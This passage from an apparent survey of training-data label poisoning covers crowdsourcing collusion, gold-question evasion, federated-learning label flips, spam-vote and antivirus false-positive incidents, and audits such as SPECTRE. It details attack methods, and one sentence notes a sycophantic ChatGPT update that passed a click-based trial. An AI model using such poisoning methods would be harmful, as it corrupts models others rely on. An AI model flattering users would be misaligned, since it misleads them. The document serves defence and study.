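| Share of colluders | Items wrong, random assignment | Items wrong, colluders choose |
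|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 50.0% |

Whether workers are assigned recordings at random or choose their own matters even more for a targeted attack. Dahme's attack relabelled 48 of about 182 truck recordings. With five workers per recording and random assignment, a group that made up 10% of the pool would relabel only one or two truck recordings on average. If workers could choose their recordings, one person with three accounts could relabel all 48.

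Sites that collect public ratings often let people rate whatever they like and set no limit on the number of ratings per item. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) proved in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* that if no item on such a site has more than r honest labels, any group of more than r accounts that mislabels every item makes majority voting wrong on all of them. With five honest labels per item, six accounts are enough, however many honest users the site has.

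The same proof covers the algorithm behind Dawid–Skene when it starts from the majority vote. The first round treats the six accounts as perfectly reliable and the honest workers as liars, and later rounds never correct the mistake.

### Attackers who behave well to gain influence

Colluding workers can be more effective if they lie about only some items. Miao and colleagues designed an attack in which malicious workers agree with honest ones on items where the answer is too clear to overturn. Dawid–Skene then rates the malicious workers as highly reliable, and they use the extra influence on items where honest workers disagree.

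The attacker looks for the labels that maximise

number of answers changed + λ × total estimated reliability of the malicious workers,

where λ sets the importance of looking trustworthy. The attack alternates between running Dawid–Skene and adjusting the false labels.

Miao and colleagues took real labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, and added simulated attackers who knew all of those labels. In one dataset, 64 workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, with about eight labels per photograph. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed the answer for nearly half of the photographs. Workers who always contradicted the honest answer, or chose at random, changed very few answers.

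Two malicious workers who each supplied 250 labels were enough to change more than 10% of the answers for photographs of smiles. Each photograph had about eight labels from honest workers, who were probably closely divided on most of the answers that changed. On 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, the attack never changed more than about 2% of the answers. Despite having only three labels each, pairs of product descriptions were harder to attack than the photographs, perhaps because people agree more readily about products.

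These figures may overstate the harm, because Miao and colleagues counted changes from the answers before the attack, which were not always correct, so some changes may have fixed mistakes. The attack still beat the two simpler strategies when the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30% of the items. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* studies attackers who don't know the aggregation method and who also choose which items to label.

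*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents attacks on numerical ratings instead of classes. In the main example, 38 real workers had rated the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The aggregation method gave more weight to workers whose ratings were usually close to the combined result. The researchers added enough simulated attackers to make up 10% of the workers, which meant one false rating for each of 60 targeted texts.

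The attack produced an average squared error of 93.69, equivalent to moving each rating by about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale. That is a large effect for attackers who supplied one rating in eleven and had to stay within the range of the honest ratings. When Fang and colleagues raised the attackers' share to 20%, the aggregation method gave them more weight than it gave the honest workers.

One of their defences sorts the ratings for each item from lowest to highest, splits them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. A few extreme ratings then affect only the outer groups. On a set of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious sources, the squared error was still 14.57, which corresponds to an error of about 3.8 degrees. Another defence, which removes the workers whose absence would change the results most, worked better, but the developer has to know how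 many attackers there are.

Neither study trained a model on the corrupted labels, so they show only that false answers can survive aggregation.

### Workers who share gold questions

Gold questions should catch people who lie often, but they are less effective against a targeted attack. If the gold questions cover ten classes equally, a worker who mislabels every truck but gets everything else right would score 90%, above Figure Eight's threshold of 70%.

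Workers who can recognise gold questions can give false answers to many more of the other questions. Checco and colleagues showed how a group of workers could recognise them by counting how often each question appears. Experts have to write the answers to gold questions, so a project usually has few gold questions and shows each one to many workers. Suppose there are 100 gold questions, and 50 workers each complete the opening quiz and one page of tasks. Each gold question will have appeared 5.5 times on average, whereas an ordinary question goes to at most three workers under the default settings.

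In the proposed system, a browser plug-in sends a fingerprint of every question to a shared server, which counts the matches and warns workers about likely gold questions. Approximate matching also lets the system group questions that differ only slightly, such as sums with different numbers.

Checco and colleagues tested the idea on logs from 336 workers who had classified political texts. They simulated all the workers using the plug-in and spending time only on the questions it flagged. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above 70%. In most versions of the test, workers eventually needed only a fifth of the original time, because they could ignore eight questions out of ten. On a larger project with 230 workers, workers saved about half their time.

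The assumption that all workers collude is important. If only 10% shared information, Checco and colleagues expected the time saved to be negligible, because the group would recognise too few gold questions before the job ended.

In another experiment, 244 real workers had to find complaints about size or fit in reviews of clothes and shoes. Some workers saw a warning on every gold question. They spent more time on those questions but did not neglect the others, and average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. When the warnings were unreliable, workers behaved much as they did without the plug-in. The workers knew that the employer had supplied the plug-in, and nobody had asked them to do harm. The experiment therefore suggests that ordinary workers might not abuse such a tool, but it provides little evidence about saboteurs.

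More gold questions would make the attack harder, but Checco and colleagues estimated that raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a project. Showing the least-used gold question each time made almost no difference. Keeping the same workers for longer should help more, because gold questions are repeated less often when a few people do most of the work. A developer could also generate new gold questions automatically, as long as they looked different enough that the attack couldn't match them.

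### Finding dishonest workers from their labels

A developer can also look for suspicious workers without using any known answers. When workers disagree about an item, Jagabathula and colleagues assign one penalty point to each answer and split it equally among the workers who chose that answer. If four workers say "truck" and one says "car", the four get a quarter of a point each and the one gets a full point. Workers with high average penalties are probably careless or dishonest.

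This version fails if colluders outnumber honest workers on the items they attack, because the honest workers then get the larger penalties. A stricter version gives the whole point for each answer to one worker who gave it, choosing workers so that the points are spread as evenly as possible. If six accounts mislabel all of 6,000 items, they must take 6,000 points between them, or 1,000 each. Thousands of honest workers share the other 6,000, so the attackers stand out even though they won every vote.

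In tests on five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with the highest penalties improved the accuracy of six aggregation methods by an average of 9.8%. This is some of the best evidence from real workers, but it doesn't show how well the method catches a determined group, because nobody knew whether the removed workers were malicious or just bad at the task.

*Detecting Adversaries in Crowdsourcing* looks at patterns of agreement between workers, which can reveal cooperating groups. Colluders can make these patterns less obvious by disagreeing with one another on items whose labels they aren't trying to change.

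Jagabathula and colleagues also proved a limit for any method that uses only the labels. In their proof, each attacker labels the same items as one honest worker and gives the opposite answers. Suppose only ten honest people have reviewed a group of 200 obscure products. If ten fake accounts mirror them, the two sets of reviews are equally consistent, and the labels give no way to tell which set is honest. In the worst case, any method gets at least 100 of the products wrong. Thousands of other honest reviewers on the site would not help, because they never reviewed these products.

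### What a few trusted ratings can do

A developer can break this tie by checking some of the items. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) that this can work even when most workers are adversaries who know everything about the honest ones and coordinate perfectly.

The aim is to select the best items from a collection, such as good examples for a training set. A share α of the workers is honest. Honest workers make independent errors but agree with the developer on average, so they should form one large group with similar opinions. The adversaries may form other groups, but there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. If 20% of the workers are honest, the developer has to choose among at most five groups, and can do so by rating a few random items and seeing which group agrees with those ratings.

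In practice, two workers seldom rate the same items, so the groups are hard to see. The algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a table in which many workers have similar preferences, then compares the result with the developer's ratings. To select the best share β of the items, with an average quality within ε of the true best on a scale from 0 to 1, it is enough to have on the order of

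1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each worker

and log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) ratings from the developer.

The number of items that the developer and each worker have to rate doesn't increase with the size of the collection, provided the number of workers grows with it. Suppose 20% of workers are honest, and the developer wants the best half of the items with an error of at most 0.1. Ignoring constants, the developer has to rate about 920 items, which is realistic, but each worker has to rate about 2.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary. Their proof shows that trusted ratings can be enough in principle, but it doesn't show that this algorithm is practical.

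Unlike gold questions, trusted ratings let the developer choose which items to check after the workers have finished, so colluders can't recognise those items while they work. But the proof also requires the developer to assign items at random, so it doesn't cover workers who choose their own items. Fake accounts make the problem harder because they reduce the share of honest workers, and halving that share multiplies the ratings needed from each worker by eight.

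Without trusted ratings, honest workers have to be in the majority. Kleindessner and Awasthi's *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* studies methods that allow for perfect collusion among almost half of the workers. If adversaries outnumber honest workers, they can form a group that is just as consistent as the honest one, and no one can tell from the labels alone which group to believe.

### Federated learning

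These checks all fail when only the labeller sees the items. In federated learning, each participant, such as a phone, keeps its own data and labels. A server sends out the current model, a few participants train it on their data, and the server averages the parameters they send back. A participant can therefore flip labels without anyone else voting on the same items.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, simulated 50 participants and divided the CIFAR-10 training images equally among them. The server picked five participants in each of 200 rounds. Malicious participants relabelled all their dog images as cats but otherwise followed the rules, so they needed no knowledge of the model.

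One malicious participant out of 50 had no measurable effect on average. With five malicious participants (10%), the share of test dogs that the model recognised fell by 7.9 percentage points. It fell by 25.4 points with 20% and by 49.5 points with 30%. With 40%, the model recognised no test dogs. As with the truck recordings, overall accuracy reflected little of the damage, falling only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

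The timing of the attack mattered as much as the number of malicious participants. If the attack stopped after round 75, the model recovered, because honest participants kept training it on correct labels. Attacks in the last rounds did more harm. The model recognised 57.5% of dogs when at least one malicious participant took part in the final round, compared with 73.1% when none did. An attacker may be able to raise the chance that malicious participants take part. Google's keyboard app, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker could keep devices available during the day, when most honest phones are in use.

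Tolpegin and colleagues also found a way to identify the attackers. The server takes each participant's changes to the parameters that determine the score for one class, such as "dog", and reduces them to two numbers. On a plot, malicious and honest participants formed separate clusters, even when only 2% were malicious. The method requires the server to see each participant's changes separately, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who tried to avoid detection, for instance by changing the labels on only some of their dog images.

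The simulated attackers were also unusually powerful. With 10% malicious participants and five participants per round, about 42% of rounds include at least one attacker, and attackers supply at least a fifth of the average in those rounds. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that real systems are much harder to poison, because they have far more participants and an attacker is unlikely to control more than a tiny share of them.

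Large federations dilute an attacker's influence. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of a million phones and the server picks 100 at random in each round. About 90% of rounds include none of the attacker's phones, and in a round that includes one, it supplies only 1% of the average. To match the 10% in the simulation, the attacker would need 100,000 phones. Smaller federations lack this protection. If ten hospitals train a model together and all take part in every round, one hospital with corrupted labels already makes up 10% of the participants and is present in the last round.

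## Attacks and errors observed in real labelling systems

Researchers who corrupt labels in an experiment know exactly what they changed and can measure the result, but a company under attack may find out late or never. Publishing the details could also embarrass the company and help the next attacker. Public knowledge of real attacks comes from a lawsuit, company statements, conference talks and news reports, nearly all about email or antivirus software. Outsiders can influence many of the labels in both fields, and some profit when labels are wrong.

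### Votes on email

Webmail services let users mark a message as "spam" or "not spam" and use these votes to improve their filters. A spammer who controls enough accounts can use them to mark spam as "not spam".

Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others under US anti-spam law in June 2010. It alleged that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate mail (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the complaint alleged that the accounts moved up to 200,000 of the defendants' messages a day from junk folders to inboxes, and that Microsoft unblocked the mail after an associate told it these numbers proved people wanted it. If that is right, some of the damage came from a decision Microsoft made based on the false votes, rather than from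 what the filter had learned.

Claburn (2010) reported in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* that one defendant allegedly sold verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand, or $15,000 per million. All of these claims are Microsoft's. Mizhen, who had settled an earlier spam lawsuit with Microsoft for $2 million, did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to control other people's accounts. The bots voted "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the computers that sent it keep sending for longer. Stolen accounts are probably harder to spot than newly created ones, because their owners may have used them honestly for years.

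The researchers' detection method, which groups similar accounts, flagged 1.1 million "potentially compromised" accounts. They report a false-positive rate of 0.17%. If that is the share of innocent accounts wrongly flagged, the method would flag 170,000 out of 100 million innocent accounts. Some of the 1.1 million may therefore have been innocent, but this is still much stronger evidence of large-scale fraud than a complaint in a lawsuit.

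Similar attacks later hit Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) gives Google's account, writing that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein describes the campaigns as attempts and doesn't say whether any made the filter worse.

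Counts of accounts and campaigns don't measure how much extra spam reached inboxes, and they leave out campaigns that nobody noticed. A sudden surge of votes is easy to spot, so the attacks that providers know about may be the clumsier ones.

### False labels that spread between antivirus companies

Antivirus companies share suspicious files and can see one another's verdicts on VirusTotal. This helps them keep up with new malware, but it also lets one company's mistake spread to the others.

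Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes a 2009 demonstration in which a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malware, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 antivirus engines were flagging it.

Kaspersky Lab then ran a larger version of the test and presented it to journalists in January 2010. Its staff created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Reuters later mentioned ten files because it counted only those with false detections, while a statement by Kaspersky Lab (2015) mentions all 20. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) credits the ten-file test to the magazine rather than to Kaspersky Lab.

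Securelist gives no results for the other ten files, which could have served as a control. Without a control, it is hard to say how many of the 14 companies copied Kaspersky Lab. Securelist says that some detections probably came from engines with aggressive general rules for spotting suspicious files.

An accident that same spring is better evidence of copying. Panda Security had published a harmless file that its servers flagged on purpose, so that customers could check their connection to them. On 20 March 2010, Kaspersky Lab's engine began wrongly flagging the file as Bredolab, a real family of malware. By mid-May, more than 20 other engines were flagging it too, most of them as Bredolab. So many engines are unlikely to have made the same specific mistake independently. Kaspersky Lab removed its detection in early June, after Panda wrote about the problem.

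The way magazines tested antivirus products rewarded copying. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so testers labelled many of them using the antivirus engines' own verdicts. A product that correctly left a harmless file alone could then look worse than competitors that flagged it. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, analysts from Kaspersky Lab and its competitor ESET recommended smaller tests with properly checked files. They didn't blame VirusTotal, whose operators had never endorsed using it to check samples or compare products.

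Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, also ran a test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described it to KrebsOnSecurity more than three years later. He recalled that the company sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. He said seven products flagged the files at once and half of all products did so a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them itself.

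Copying matters to anyone who trains a malware detector on these verdicts, because if 14 companies copy a fifteenth, the file gets 15 votes based on one judgement.

### Doctored files in 2012 and 2013

In these tests, companies mislabelled their own harmless files. Starting in 2012, somebody attacked the antivirus companies in earnest by adding bits of malicious code to popular, legitimate programs.

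Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, reports that for several months his company's laboratory received slightly altered copies of the Steam games client, the Chinese messaging program QQ and a games program from the Russian company Mail.ru. The laboratory's automated system reasonably judged the copies malicious and stored several dozen of them. When the real publishers released updates in November 2012, the system flagged these too because they closely resembled the stored files, even though the attacker had not tampered with the genuine programs.

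On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a small utility, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that Microsoft corrected the mistake within eight hours. The paper traces the mistake to hundreds of clean files that had arrived the day before, in which somebody had planted fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies use to recognise malware.

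*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), by the same two Microsoft employees, reports about 300 more doctored clean files between 6 March and 12 April, then about 2,000 files of meaningless junk from the end of April. Batchelder and Jia thought the attacker was probing for weaknesses, first in Microsoft's automated systems and then in its detection patterns. The junk files nearly caused another false detection. Two doctored files also appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products, so the false labels had begun to reach the data used to measure accuracy.

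Batchelder and Jia also searched three months of records for signs that someone had already used Microsoft's software to carry out an attack. They found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive. Even with full access to its own records, Microsoft could not tell whether it had missed an attack.

Microsoft's incident is the best documented of these, since the company admitted an embarrassing failure and gave dates and numbers. But both Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab describe failures in automated systems that write or match detection patterns. The incidents show that outsiders could get false malware labels into antivirus databases, but they provide no measurements of a machine learning model trained on those labels. Lan and colleagues could only simulate that training in a laboratory version of the attack.

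### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees had accused their old company of attacks of this kind. They said that for more than ten years, mainly between 2009 and 2013, it had secretly tricked competitors into flagging harmless files, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. The targets allegedly included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The two said Kaspersky wanted to punish companies that copied his company's work.

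Kaspersky Lab flatly denied this and pointed out it had been a victim itself. Both accusers were anonymous and declined to describe any particular attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident.

Two weeks later, Reuters reported on emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to discuss using false positives against AVG. In one, he appeared to claim that a similar operation had succeeded against a Chinese competitor in 2002 and 2003. If genuine, the emails support the claim that he considered such attacks, but, as Reuters noted, they do not confirm that an attack on AVG took place. In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be legitimate and that Reuters was taking supposed statements out of context.

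Other companies' accounts do not settle the question. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that bad samples had arrived in waves about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Microsoft's trouble began that March, so there may have been more than one attacker. An Avast executive suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Sharov, whose company competes with Kaspersky Lab, said it was not clear to him that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone.

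When antivirus companies met privately in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, some participants suspected another antivirus company, while others suspected a malware author trying to learn how to avoid detection. They reached no conclusion. Batchelder had told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit, because he thought it more important to fix the industry's reliance on trust.

### How quickly engines learn from what strangers upload

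In 2015, security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept one another's verdicts. An experiment in *MalFusion* (2024) suggests that strangers could still cause antivirus engines to adopt false labels. Shaila G and Faloutsos tested the engines on VirusTotal with programs for small internet-connected devices.

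The researchers first altered text inside known malware, such as error messages, without changing what the malware did. Most antivirus engines stopped recognising it, but within two weeks of the upload, most had begun to flag the altered versions. The researchers then put the same altered text into a harmless 41-line program that sorts numbers, which no engine had flagged in its original form.

| Program uploaded | Engines flagging it at first | Engines flagging it later |
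|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 25.4 | Not reported |
| Malware with altered text | 2.5 | 20.5 after two weeks |
| Harmless program with text from the original malware | 22.9 | 35.9 after a year |
| Harmless program with the researchers' altered text | 6.9 | 22.3 after a year |

These are averages for one type of processor, and the results for the other type were similar. The last row is the most important because the researchers had made up the altered text, so engines could hardly have associated it with malware except through the researchers' uploads. The researchers, who were outsiders, had caused some commercial products to treat a harmless feature of their choosing as a sign of malware.

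At first, only six of the 70 harmless programs with altered text were flagged by more than eight engines, the researchers' threshold. That number rose over the following year, but this may have been because engines copied one another's verdicts on programs that had been on VirusTotal all that time, rather than because they had become more sensitive to the text. A tiny sorting program also gives an engine little besides the text to judge, so a real application with the same text might look less suspicious. The researchers could not see inside the engines, so they could not tell whether any learning came from retraining a model or from adding a pattern to a list.

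The engines that caught the most malware each wrongly flagged at least 20% of the harmless programs that contained text from the original malware.

Somebody has also flooded VirusTotal with variants of real malware. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same creation time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program to generate variants of a single file. Some variants would not run but still received the ransomware label.

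AVID classifies this as data poisoning, but its entry gives no motive and no measurements of any model before and after the incident. The person responsible may have wanted to corrupt training data or to test which variants the engines would catch.

Most of the antivirus incidents made harmless files look malicious. Criminals usually want malware to look harmless, and *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018) mentions one way to do this. Attackers generated artificial traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies the publisher of a program. A system that treats reputation as evidence of safety could then label malware from that publisher as harmless.

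### Ordinary errors that can hide an attack

Datasets contain many accidental labelling errors. Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. Correcting or removing these errors did not change the models' rankings.

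Several of the attacks in earlier sections needed wrong labels on less than 3.3% of the data. At that rate, 1,650 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would be mislabelled, while FLIP planted a nearly perfect backdoor with 1,000 wrong labels. Dahme mislabelled only 0.5% of the sound recordings. Training sets may have different error rates from test sets, but a developer who finds that 3% of the labels are wrong cannot tell from this number alone whether someone attacked the data. The pattern of errors is more informative. If a quarter of the trucks are labelled "car" and nearly everything else is right, the developer has good reason to investigate.

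The labelling industry produces plenty of bad work without apparent sabotage, such as the gibberish from Scale AI's contributors and the AI-generated work in Cox's report. Chatbot-written labels may do more harm than randomly clicked ones because they can share the same errors. If five annotators paste a question into the same chatbot, their majority vote is little more reliable than a single answer. The antivirus engines that copied one another had the same problem.

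A saboteur can also pass off deliberate errors as carelessness by claiming to have been tired or in a hurry, and the labels may not prove otherwise. Intent is easier to infer when the errors all favour one outcome, but even that pattern can have an innocent explanation, such as a misread instruction.

Hackers also target labelling companies. In April 2026, Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed a security breach that may have exposed company and user data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

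TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) traces the breach to a "poisoned" update of LiteLLM, an open-source software library. "Poisoned" here means that the update contained malicious code, not false labels. The reports describe the exposure of data, which requires only read access, whereas changing labels would also require write access.

Stolen information could still make a later attack easier. The Next Web reports that the breach may have revealed how leading AI companies train their models. Many of the strongest attacks in experiments require this kind of knowledge or, like FLIP, a copy of much of the training data.

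### Controls that services use

Email and antivirus companies have to accept data from strangers, so they try to limit the effect that any one stranger's data can have. Bursztein recommends three controls for systems that learn from user reports.

A service can limit the influence of each user or internet address on the training data by capping the number of reports it uses from each account, or by giving each further report less weight. Suppose an account's first report counts fully, its second counts half, its third counts a third, and so on. A thousand reports from one account would then count as about 7.5 full reports.

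Attackers get around such limits by using more accounts. With a cap of ten votes a day per account, the 200,000 daily votes in the Hotmail complaint would take 20,000 accounts, which would have cost $300 at the alleged price of $15 per thousand. Bursztein acknowledges the problem and describes limits on accounts and addresses as a major reason for the black market in both. A cap therefore helps only if accounts are hard to get, and the 1.1 million suspect accounts found in 2011 suggest that they were not hard to get.

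Bursztein's second control is to compare each new model with the one it will replace. In a "dark launch", the new model processes the same live traffic as the old one, but its decisions have no effect on users. If the new model lets through thousands of messages that the old one blocked, engineers can examine those messages before releasing it. They can also test the new model on a small share of traffic or on past data.

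Such a comparison should catch a sudden attack more easily than a gradual one. If each week's false votes change only a few decisions, every new model will look much like the last, even after months of drift. Comparing the new model with a much older version would reveal the drift, but also every legitimate change since then. The conclusion also depends on how the service judges the results. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update did well in a trial that the company judged partly by users' clicks.

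Bursztein also advises services to check that user reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before imposing penalties. In 2017, for example, users of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to try to lower its ranking. Services also should not assume that whoever benefits from fake votes paid for them, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to hide their own involvement or to get those people punished.

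Antivirus companies made similar changes in response to the doctored files. Batchelder and Jia report that Microsoft began to detect doctored clean files automatically, required closer matches before flagging a file, and stopped its automated rules from giving extra weight to files that other companies had flagged. It also began asking for confirmation of where shared samples came from. AVG's former technology chief said that the waves of bad samples stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its engine, although the attackers may have stopped for other reasons.

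The third control is a trusted test set, which Bursztein calls a "golden dataset". It contains attacks and legitimate items that the company has checked, and a new model must classify them correctly before release. User votes cannot change these labels, so the test can reveal damage that does not show in the training data.

A trusted test set works only for the kinds of items it contains. If one spammer's messages make up 0.01% of all mail, a representative test set of 10,000 messages would contain about one of them. Antivirus companies have the same difficulty with harmless programs. Sharov said Dr.Web checks incoming samples against its collection of clean files but can never collect every clean file. Batchelder and Jia list large collections of clean files among Microsoft's standard protections against false positives, yet the wrong detection of the printer installer reached customers.

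## Experiments on finding and removing corrupted labels

A trusted test set can show that a model has gone wrong, but not which labels are responsible. A label audit tries to find those labels, usually by scoring how suspicious each training example is and then deleting or relabelling the most suspicious ones. Unlike checks on individual workers, an audit doesn't require a record of who supplied each label.

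### Comparing an example with its neighbours or its class

The simplest audits assume that similar examples should have the same label. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) find the k training examples most similar to each example, and give it their most common label if at least a fraction η of them have that label. With k = 10 and η = 50%, a message labelled "ordinary" is relabelled "spam" if seven of the ten messages most similar to it are labelled "spam".

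Experiments on relabelling used tumour records, handwritten 1s and 7s, and emails, with 100 training examples from each dataset. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on the tumours, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the emails. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the tumours and emails, and slightly above it on the digits. On data that had not been attacked, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels where the two classes overlap.

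The attack was fairly easy to detect, because label flips meant to cause as many errors as possible tend to fall far from the boundary between classes, where a wrong label stands out among its neighbours. Paudice and colleagues also chose k using 100 correctly labelled validation examples, as many as they had for training.

Another audit compares each example with the average of every class. It averages the features of all examples with the same label. The suspicion score is

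similarity to the best-matching class average − similarity to the average of its own label's class.

A truck labelled "deer" might have a similarity of 0.8 to the truck average and 0.3 to the deer average, which gives a score of 0.5. An example that matches its own class best scores zero. Mislabelled examples distort the averages, so a more robust version leaves out the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculates the average.

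### Confident Learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) use a classifier's predictions to find wrong labels. They split the data into four parts and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the other three, so no model is used to check labels it was trained on. Each class's threshold is the average probability that the models give to that class on examples labelled with it. For each example, the method finds the classes whose probabilities reach their thresholds and picks the most probable of them. If that class differs from the example's label, the method counts the example as a likely error. The developer deletes the likely errors and trains a new model, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples.

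Separate thresholds for each class help when one class is rare. Suppose the models give "car" an average probability of 90% on examples labelled "car", but give "truck" an average of only 40% on examples labelled "truck". If an image labelled "car" gets 50% for "car" and 45% for "truck", "car" is still the most probable class, but the image reaches only the threshold for trucks, so the method flags it.

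Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so every truck is equally likely to be labelled "car". Careless annotators' errors may roughly meet this condition, but errors introduced by an attacker who picks particular trucks to mislabel do not.

The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It found label errors in a dataset of handwritten digits that people had presumed to be error-free, and using it to clean Amazon product reviews improved a sentiment model. However, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors it flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well those that humans recognised.

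### Searching the features of the trained model

Some audits look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record each image's features from one of its last layers. Within each class, they subtract the average and find the direction in which the features vary most. An image's suspicion score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. They delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as they think an attacker could have corrupted, and train again.

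The idea is that a class labelled "bird" may contain thousands of real birds and a few hundred planes with a trigger. The network relies heavily on the trigger to classify those planes as birds, so their features move away from those of real birds. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction and ε is the corrupted share of the class. At 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at smaller distances.

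In experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 corrupted images, or 5% of a class, were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Deleting the images flagged as suspicious often removed all the corrupted ones. After retraining, the model's error rate on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the method fails when ordinary images vary more in some other direction. It then deletes correctly labelled images and leaves the corrupted ones. Against one backdoor, it failed when there were between 64 and 256 corrupted images, and 125 were enough to give the attack a 63% success rate.

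SPECTRE first estimates the average and spread of the ordinary images, using statistics that a small number of corrupted images can't distort much. It then rescales the features so that ordinary images vary equally in every direction, which makes the corrupted group easier to see. It scores each image by combining its total distance from the average with its distance along the directions that still vary most. In the same test, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely for every number of corrupted images tested.

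Jha and colleagues tried these defences on FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. With 1,500 flips and the faint wave pattern as the trigger, the attack still succeeded 79.4% of the time after the spectral signature defence and 86.3% after a defence that splits each class into clusters. SPECTRE reduced the success rate to 1.7% and left clean accuracy at 91.5%, higher than without a defence. Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE for that reason but did not report how many correct labels it deletes.

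### Why the poisoned model is a poor place to look

In an October 2026 study, Dey and Islam measured that drawback and investigated why so many audits perform poorly against FLIP. In their main experiment, they kept the labels and the audit the same and changed only the features. They scored audits by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

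An attacker flipped 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels to make a model classify images of dogs that contained a trigger as cats. A neighbour test scored each image by the share of its nearest neighbours that had a different label.

| Source of the features | AUROC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
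| The same network design trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

When a network is trained on dog images labelled "cat", it learns to give them features that resemble those of cats. Their nearest neighbours are then real cats, which have the same label, so the neighbour test does not flag them. Jha and colleagues had observed images with flipped labels merging with the target class in this way. An encoder trained without the labels still places most of these dogs among other dogs.

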